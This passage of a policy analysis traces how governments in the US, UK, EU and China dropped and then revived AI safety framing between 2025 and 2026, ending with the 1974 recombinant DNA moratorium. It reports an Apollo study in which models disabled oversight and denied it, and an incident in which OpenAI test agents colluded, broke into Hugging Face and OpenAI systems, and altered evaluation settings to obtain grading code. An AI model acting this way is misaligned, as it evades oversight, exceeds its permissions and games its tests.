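Proposals in Congress went further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a Great American AI Act with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that its bar on state laws would make it do more harm than good. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large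 developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
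- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act is the clearest case of safety framing among the three bills, because it deals with unintended harm. But none of them is law, and each would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

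### The states that kept safety duties

The American states did not follow Washington's turn away from safety. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict frontier AI bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, S.B. 53, and in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act. Trump's officials were campaigning against such laws when both were signed. Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026.

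All three laws require a large developer to write a plan for preventing severe harm, publish it (usually with sensitive parts removed), assess its models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks it finds. CSIS found that every American bill it studied covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and that most also cover loss of control. The harms have to be very large, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

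These laws are evidence against the idea that attention simply ran out. Legislators in Sacramento and Albany followed the same news as officials in Washington, yet they passed their laws after the Paris summit, when interest in safety had supposedly faded. California's law is also hard to reconcile with the competition view, because the state is home to most of the leading American developers and would lose the most if they slowed down or left.

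The competition view can partly account for this, since the laws put little burden on companies. Leading developers already do much of what the laws require, and CSIS found that the stricter proposals failed. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement, though Illinois kept it. Governors also have less reason than presidents to think about China.

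### Britain's unwritten bill

Britain's strategy favoured growth well before anyone proposed a safety summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this emphasis through a 2021 plan to make the country "a global AI superpower" and a 2022 paper in which the government told regulators to attend to serious risks and leave "hypothetical" ones alone. The white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, a week after the open letter calling for a pause in training, left AI to the existing regulators and proposed no new law. That November, Rishi Sunak added the Bletchley summit and a testing institute to this approach without replacing it, so returning to a growth agenda required less change than Britain's language at the summit suggests.

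Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. On 13 January 2025, its government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In the introduction, Peter Kyle, the technology minister, wrote that Britain should lead in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety". Later that year, Ritchie and colleagues wrote that the promised law had still not appeared.

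A change of governing party cannot explain this turn, because the party that made it had promised more regulation. Trump's policies cannot fully explain it either, because he took office a week after Kyle's plan appeared, although everyone already knew he would be president.

Opportunity framing was still strong in June 2026. *London Tech Week 2026* (tenpolicyupdates, 2026) listed £1.1 billion for AI hardware, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and a planned law for "AI Growth Labs", where companies could try out products under relaxed rules. The government also founded an AI Economics Institute, modelled on the AI Security Institute, to study jobs and productivity.

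Andy Burnham became prime minister the next month and broke up the science and technology department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Burnham promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" for AI. But the government was unsure which risks it wanted to address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had told a party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because, he said, copyright law already made it illegal to build a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer Breese quoted thought Narayan was overstating the law, because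 developers who train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit but are not forbidden to train.

Narayan avoided the word "risk" in his February 2026 foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*. Eight months later, in his Imperial College London speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority". He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reported his warning that a major cyberattack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems was "likely, if not inevitable".

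On 19 October the government did take a small step towards legislation by proposing an amendment to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly. On this reading, if a power company relied on an AI model, for example, ministers could inspect the model's developer anywhere in the world, require tests and impose penalties. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine such large powers, and feared that they would delay British access to new models.

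A committee of MPs thought the existing powers were much too weak. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, members from three parties concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They listed ten gaps, including the absence of a legal right to examine a model before release, a general duty to report incidents, and a power to halt a deployment. They thought better safeguards would help growth because people will not adopt AI they distrust.

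On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the main proposal, a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said Britain might pass such a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

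The fear had some basis, since the June order had shown how quickly foreign users could lose a model. But a British law may have only a modest effect on access. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. Britain had no frontier law and the EU had a demanding one, so the gap of four percentage points is a very rough guide to how much regulation limits access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

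Reynolds held back because his country depended on another country's companies. He did not deny the danger, which his government had spent two months talking about. The simplest version of the competition view explains little of this, because it concerns countries that want to win. A country that relies on the leader's models may also give up safety rules if it thinks the leader or its companies will punish it for having them.

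### What the European Union delayed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and based its rules on how AI is used. If an employer uses AI to sort job applications, or a bank uses it to assess borrowers, the system counts as "high-risk" and its provider has to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The EU enacted the law in June 2024. CSIS judged that it covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

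European officials soon worried that the continent was falling behind. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China, partly because its rules burdened young technology companies. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify several digital laws.

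The final version of the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues reported, moving the main date from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were late. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect the same day. It can now evaluate those models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. These are the strongest powers over frontier developers that any Bletchley signatory outside China has enacted.

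The EU delayed its rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing, which rights groups and trade unions had wanted governments to put first, but kept to its timetable on frontier models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if governments had been correcting a narrow safety agenda. Trump's revocation of Biden's order is also evidence against that explanation, because it removed the provisions on discrimination and work together with the safety tests.

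The competition view fits better. High-risk rules apply to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the rules on the most capable models apply mostly to American companies. Europe has few frontier developers, of which Mistral, in France, is the best known. Inertia is also a plausible explanation, because the duties on general-purpose models had already applied for a year and the EU could keep them by doing nothing.

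### China and the word *anquan*

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for human control of AI and for testing systems according to their level of risk, and objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold others back. China published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. In July 2025 it added a Global AI Governance Action Plan, with a proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, signed the agreement to establish that body in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

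In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) argued that Western countries had "gradually de-emphasized AI safety", citing the Paris and New Delhi summits and the new names of the British and American institutes. Yao wrote that China, by contrast, had emphasised "the coordinated advancement of development and security".

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) attributed nearly the same principle to the Chinese documents, but worded it in English as "balanced development and safety". The difference between "security" and "safety" probably comes from translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. *Shipin anquan* is food safety, and *guojia anquan* is national security. A translator has to choose an English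 word each time, and Yao's report uses both, sometimes on neighbouring pages.

Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change how a foreign reader classifies a text, since "AI safety" suggests concern that a model might malfunction, while "AI security" suggests concern about spies. Counting *anquan* in Chinese documents, as one can count "safety" in the summit declarations, would therefore mix the two framings. It would also include a third meaning, political stability, for which Chinese officials often use the word. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", which few people at the Bletchley summit would have called AI safety.

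A better method is to ask what harm a text describes and who or what would cause it. By this standard, China's documents contain real safety framing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the documents address "the risks of technological loss of control". China also has binding rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-made content, which the American government lacks. Those rules deal more with what people see than with what a model might do by itself.

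It is harder to say whether safety language grew in China as it faded elsewhere. The number of documents grew between 2023 and 2025, but so did the emphasis on development. In 2025 China issued guidance on its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to put AI to use in every industry, and the outline of its latest five-year plan treats models, chips, cloud services and applications as one national project. Yao wrote that global governance would "no longer just discuss" how to prevent risks, and that access and industrial uses were becoming more prominent. China seems to have kept a steady focus on *anquan* while putting more emphasis on development, rather than moving in the opposite direction from the West. Both reports come from institutions with reasons to present China as the responsible power, so the contrast they draw with other countries needs some discounting.

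### Countries that had little alarm to lose

Many governments never made catastrophic risk a large part of their strategies, so their focus on other goals is not a retreat from safety. Yao lists several that want "sovereign AI", meaning systems they can run and control themselves. Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, between 2024 and 2028. Malaysia has built a national system on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. India's strategy already stressed access in 2018.

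The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (skills, infrastructure and the means to use AI) first. Most other groups, such as researchers and campaigners, put safety first. Governments therefore seem to have had different priorities from the other groups, and their interests explain this more easily than a general decline in concern about safety does.

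Rival governments now agree on language about growth. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington on AI opportunity. On 2 September innovation ministers from the G20, including China's and the EU's, agreed on a text favouring pro-innovation policy, training and investment, the Washington Examiner reported.

### How the changes compare

| Government | Position in 2023 | Turn towards growth | Position by December 2026 |
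|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Reporting duties and safety tests for the largest models (October) | January 2025, when Trump revoked the order; Action Plan in July | Security framing since April 2026; voluntary access to models since June; three proposals in Congress |
| American states | No frontier AI laws | None, though California vetoed a strict bill in September 2024 | Safety duties in California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (2026) |
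| United Kingdom | Light regulation (March); summit and testing institute (November) | January 2025 | Safety language back since October 2026; no frontier AI law |
| European Union | AI Act under negotiation, with new rules for general-purpose models | February to November 2025 | High-risk duties delayed to December 2027; powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| China | Global AI Governance Initiative (October) | Growing stress on development in 2025 | *Anquan* and development together; new organisation signed in July 2026 |

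Washington, London and Brussels all turned towards growth in the first weeks of 2025. Shared fatigue with safety could explain that timing, but not the differences in what they did next. Boredom gives officials no particular reason to drop rules that burden local companies while keeping those that burden foreign ones, or to refuse compulsory tests while ordering a company to shut out foreigners. The attention cycle better explains the American and British changes of 2026, when officials who had shown little interest in frontier risks took them up again.

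Overall the differences favour the competition view, with one large exception. China is competing for the lead as hard as anyone, so on that view it should have dropped safety language along with the United States, but it did not. China may gain from rules that slow the leader, but that explanation is needed only because China kept using safety language. A government's competitive position seems to be a good guide to what it will make compulsory, and for whom, but a much poorer guide to how often its officials mention danger, since talk commits a government to little and can win allies.

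## What preceded the turn of 2025 and the return of 2026

Dates can rule out some explanations of the two turns. But officials often decide months before they announce anything, so the best evidence is the earliest sign that a government had committed itself.

### From Seoul to Paris

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | France's AI commission warns of economic decline | Economic stakes |
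| May 2024 | Leaders in Seoul drop the warning of catastrophe | Framing |
| July 2024 | Republicans promise to repeal Biden's AI order; Britain's new government commissions a growth plan | Politics |
| September 2024 | Draghi reports that Europe is losing ground | Economic stakes |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election | Election |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan | Framing |
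| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order; DeepSeek releases R1 | Framing; rival's capability |
| 21 January 2025 | American companies announce the Stargate data centre project | Investment |
| 9 February 2025 | Macron announces €109 billion of investment | Investment |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | Framing |

Worry about economic decline preceded the turn of 2025. France had named its own meeting the AI Action Summit by the time leaders met in Seoul, eight months before Trump returned to office. In Britain, within weeks of Labour's victory, Peter Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write the growth plan. Clifford had helped build the Bletchley safety summit as Rishi Sunak's representative in the preparations, and his plan moved Britain on from that summit.

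The American election explains the most abrupt change, the end of Biden's order. Republicans had called the order "dangerous" in their July 2024 platform, and a Democratic president would probably have kept it. But Biden was also giving more weight to growth by then, and in his last week he told agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres.

The largest investment announcements came too late to have started the turn. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years, at the White House on 21 January. Macron described his €109 billion as France's equivalent of Stargate, which suggests that one announcement helped to prompt the other. However, spending on AI had been growing since 2023, and safety language also grew that year, so rising investment alone does not displace it.

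### DeepSeek as a political event

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 solved mathematics and coding problems about as well as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI had released to the public, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had estimated the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, but commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

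On 27 January investors feared that developers might need fewer chips, and Nvidia, the main supplier, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" and said they should be "laser-focused on competing to win".

The main decisions came before the panic over DeepSeek, so the episode fits the competition view less well than it seems to. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, a week before most politicians had heard of it, and Britain had published its plan a week before the release. Vance did dismiss "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three weeks after this rival caught up, but the Paris statement kept its six references to safety. The text without the word came a year later.

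DeepSeek probably changed the mood. Politicians had feared for years that China might catch up, and DeepSeek gave them an example that voters could install on their phones. It also made it easier to believe Macron's claim that a late starter could catch up.

R1 could have revived the safety framing instead. Researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, tried 50 harmful prompts on it and reported that it blocked none of them. Governments mostly reacted to where the model came from. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned it from government devices as a security risk. Few ministers asked what a free model with weak safeguards might help people do, regardless of who built it.

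### No accident to point to

No AI system caused a large, visible disaster between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Evidence of danger grew, but mostly in laboratories. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Apollo gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers meant to replace or restrain them. Some models tried to switch off the oversight, and o1 usually denied it when questioned. This behavior was close to what people meant by loss of control, but it happened in a staged test and hurt nobody.

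The lack of an accident is weaker evidence for the attention cycle than it looks. There was no such accident in 2023 either, when alarm was at its highest, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why alarm later faded. The attention-cycle explanation also assumes that alarm fades when nothing renews it. That is plausible, but the dates cannot show whether this or the economic worries of the same months caused the change.

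Everyday harms were easier to see. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Four months later the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal to make such lawsuits easier. The withdrawal suggests that governments were not correcting a narrow agenda, since a case like this should then have led them to do more to protect users.

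### Talks that began before the break-in

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | US officials begin to speak of "strategic stability" with China | Diplomacy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos | Capability |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to government talks on AI | Diplomacy |
| June 2026 | Trump signs a security order; Washington bars foreigners from Anthropic's best models for 18 days | Framing |
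| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Accident |
| 2 September 2026 | G20 ministers back pro-innovation policy | Framing |
| September 2026 | A resignation at Anthropic; public alarm surges | Public attention |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Washington and Beijing announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Diplomacy |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election |
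| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Diplomacy |

Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI two months before the July break-in, so the break-in did not prompt the agreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing.

A new capability is a more likely cause. The day before that meeting, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 gave both governments a reason to talk, because Chinese models would probably soon match them.

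The United States and China had tried talks before, in 2024, when Biden's officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. By 2026 Singer saw more interest on the Chinese side, citing Shanghai AI Lab, which had built its own tests for extreme risks. A co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's.

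The May agreement may also have had little to do with AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments published at Stanford University, described US-China relations as recovering from their lowest point in about half a century as both sides lost interest in economic separation. American officials had adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Governments that are trying to get along look for subjects to discuss, and AI was an obvious one. In June, the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation, according to Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

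Some Americans wanted the talks for competitive reasons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reported former officials' view that a dialogue on safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the alarm of autumn

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, examined their records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test,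 rather than stealing the answers.

The agents also got into OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, according to a company account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Public concern peaked later than one would expect if the break-in alone had caused it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described a surge of attention to AI risk in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade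 at more than 10 per cent, although he considered current models low-risk.

More departures followed. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

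The dates suggest a build-up over about two months, in which METR supplied the details and insiders then told the public how worried they were. It is hard to know how much the break-in contributed. Without it, Coxon might still have resigned, and a resignation over extinction risk might still have made headlines.

The midterm elections came too late to explain the September agreement, though politicians knew they were coming. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. These are mostly the everyday concerns that critics of the Bletchley agenda had raised. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that campaign groups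 favouring safety had done well and industry groups had done poorly.

### Washington in September, Shenzhen in November

Officials prepared the September agreement during trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid exchanges on AI at the economic consultations that preceded Xi's state visit. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that threatened national security.

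The leaders' public statements were quite different. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development should always be "under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) noted that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed the warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Each government can therefore decide for itself whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in counts, and an embarrassed government has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The Associated Press (2026), in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new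 AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs and called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The two governments also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their armed forces, so the AI channel is part of a larger effort to stop accidents from turning into conflicts.

Journalists used the word "safety" more readily than the governments did. A typical CBS News headline was *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but both governments said the channel was for "incidents" and the dialogue was about "risks and benefits".

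Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, set out larger plans before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Pre-release testing would be real safety work, and Singer had recommended it as a starting point in May.

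Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima understanding also shows that the two countries were making joint statements about AI risk in the same months that safety language was fading elsewhere. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the new commitment would work.

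The commitment is also difficult to check. An inspector can count missiles, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds.

### "Super intelligence"

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" with "super intelligence". Four days earlier, in a text that Stan quoted, the White House had described the new dialogue with China as one "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

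The Chinese version of the agreement does not use the term "Super Intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements. The Americans wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council wrote "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Either the governments disagreed about what they had agreed to, or Xi accepted the term in conversation and his officials left it out.

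"Superintelligence" had been a word for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and the people who used it most were often warning about extinction. Trump adopted it because he thought "artificial" made the technology's intelligence sound "fake", not to warn of danger, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with a race that the country intends to win, and applies the new name to orders on data centres and exports that Trump had signed in 2025. The term now covers a homework helper as well as a system that could escape human control, so counting its uses in American documents would greatly overstate the level of alarm.

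### How much returned

Three weeks before the incident channel, the G20's innovation ministers agreed on their pro-innovation text. The United States, which held the presidency, had asked the group not to govern AI. The break-in was already public and METR had published its findings, so a serious accident was not enough to put safety at the centre of the ministers' statement.

The American position was fairly consistent across the two forums. After the state visit, Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. The administration would talk to the one country that could match its models, but would not let a larger group set rules. It took a similar view of rules at home. When the White House presented the "super intelligence" order alongside an industry accord, Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating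 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Rivalry also continued during the talks. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a farm deal could help Trump after his party's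 losses in the midterms. Chen's account suggests that the election gave Trump little reason to limit AI.

### Scoring the predictions

| Explanation and prediction | Turn of 2025 | Return of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention cycle: concern fades without a shock and returns after one | Partly fits, though there was no accident in 2023 either | Fits the public's alarm; the US-China talks began before the accident |
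| Competition: safety language fades after news about rivals, and returns as cheap security measures | DeepSeek came too late; older fears of falling behind fit well | Fits well, apart from the plan to share testing methods |
| Narrow agenda: governments add everyday concerns and keep frontier risks | Fits the planning of the Paris summit; does not fit Washington | Fits the midterm campaigns; does not fit the US-China agreements |

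The competition view is stronger, but only in its broader form. Politicians who feared decline in 2024 already knew they had rivals, even without DeepSeek. The broader form's prediction is also less impressive, because somebody is always worried about falling behind.

The best test between the cycle view and the competition view would be an accident with no foreign culprit, and the break-in comes close to that. An American company's system attacked another company, and no foreign government was involved. The public responded as the cycle view predicts, and several members of Congress proposed rules for unintended harm. The White House responded more as the competition view predicts, with an alert system for national security threats and no new duties for developers. Perhaps the cycle view describes voters and legislators, while the competition view describes the president's officials.

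The three explanations give little weight to what AI could do, but the first event of spring 2026 that clearly concerned AI was a new capability. Officials who had dismissed the risk may have changed their minds because Mythos found flaws in software they relied on. If so, that evidence is enough to explain why they began to listen in April, without appealing to boredom or rivalry.

### Why two turns cannot establish a cause

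The possible causes of the 2025 turn are hard to separate because they all occurred in the four weeks before the Paris summit. A new US president took office, a Chinese company triggered a fall in the stock market, and companies and governments promised hundreds of billions in investment. Separating the effect of competition from that of a change in government would require one case in which a rival caught up but the government stayed the same, and another in which the government changed but no rival caught up. Two turns are too few to provide these comparisons.

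Coincidence is also a serious problem, because striking AI news is so common. Suppose such news arrives at random, about once every two months, and never influences governments. The chance of at least one such event in any given three-month period is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 per cent. The chance of one in the three months before each of two unrelated turns is about 60 per cent. Someone looking back from a turn will therefore usually find an event that seems to have caused it. In 2025 and 2026 such news came much more often than once every two months, which makes the problem worse.

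Looking only at turns also hides the times when a supposed cause had no effect. Apollo's findings of December 2024 were alarming but changed little. The American chip controls of October 2023 did not stop the United States and China from endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. A fair test would be to list all the shocks and news about rivals, then count how often the language changed afterwards.

The two turns are also not independent, because the same president was in office for most of both and many of the same companies were involved. Officials in 2026 were also reacting to what they had dismantled in 2025. If the government had kept Biden's reporting rules, it might have learned of the risks earlier and had less need for a sudden return. Politicians act on what they expect, so an election can influence a decision made before it. Drafts, diaries and officials' testimony would show what people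 were worried about when they decided, but most of that evidence for the 2026 talks is still secret.

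## Genetic engineering from the 1974 moratorium to GM crops

Genetic engineering is an older case than AI, with open archives, and its regulation shifted in opposite directions in the United States and Europe. American scientists raised an alarm about laboratory experiments in 1974, and by 1982 the US government had relaxed most of the resulting restrictions. European governments tightened their rules on genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, after companies had started selling the crops.

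### The pause of 1974 and the rules that followed

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different sources to make recombinant DNA. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that such bacteria could spread a cancer gene among people and telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment. In 1973 another of Berg's students, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, got bacteria to copy animal DNA. The result made the fears more concrete, but it also suggested that bacteria could manufacture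 drugs.

In an open letter of July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. Like the AI researchers of 2023, they were warning about a possible harm that they had not yet observed.

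About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the paused research under safeguards, and only four or five voted against the final statement. The night before the vote, lawyers had told the scientists how courts might treat a laboratory that harmed someone. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, thought this made them more determined to settle the rules themselves (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, had asked them to continue the pause until the public could take part, but the conference did not formally discuss the request. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any specific rule.

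Like the Bletchley Declaration, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* opens with the technology's promise. It says the techniques had no practical applications yet but would probably have significant ones.

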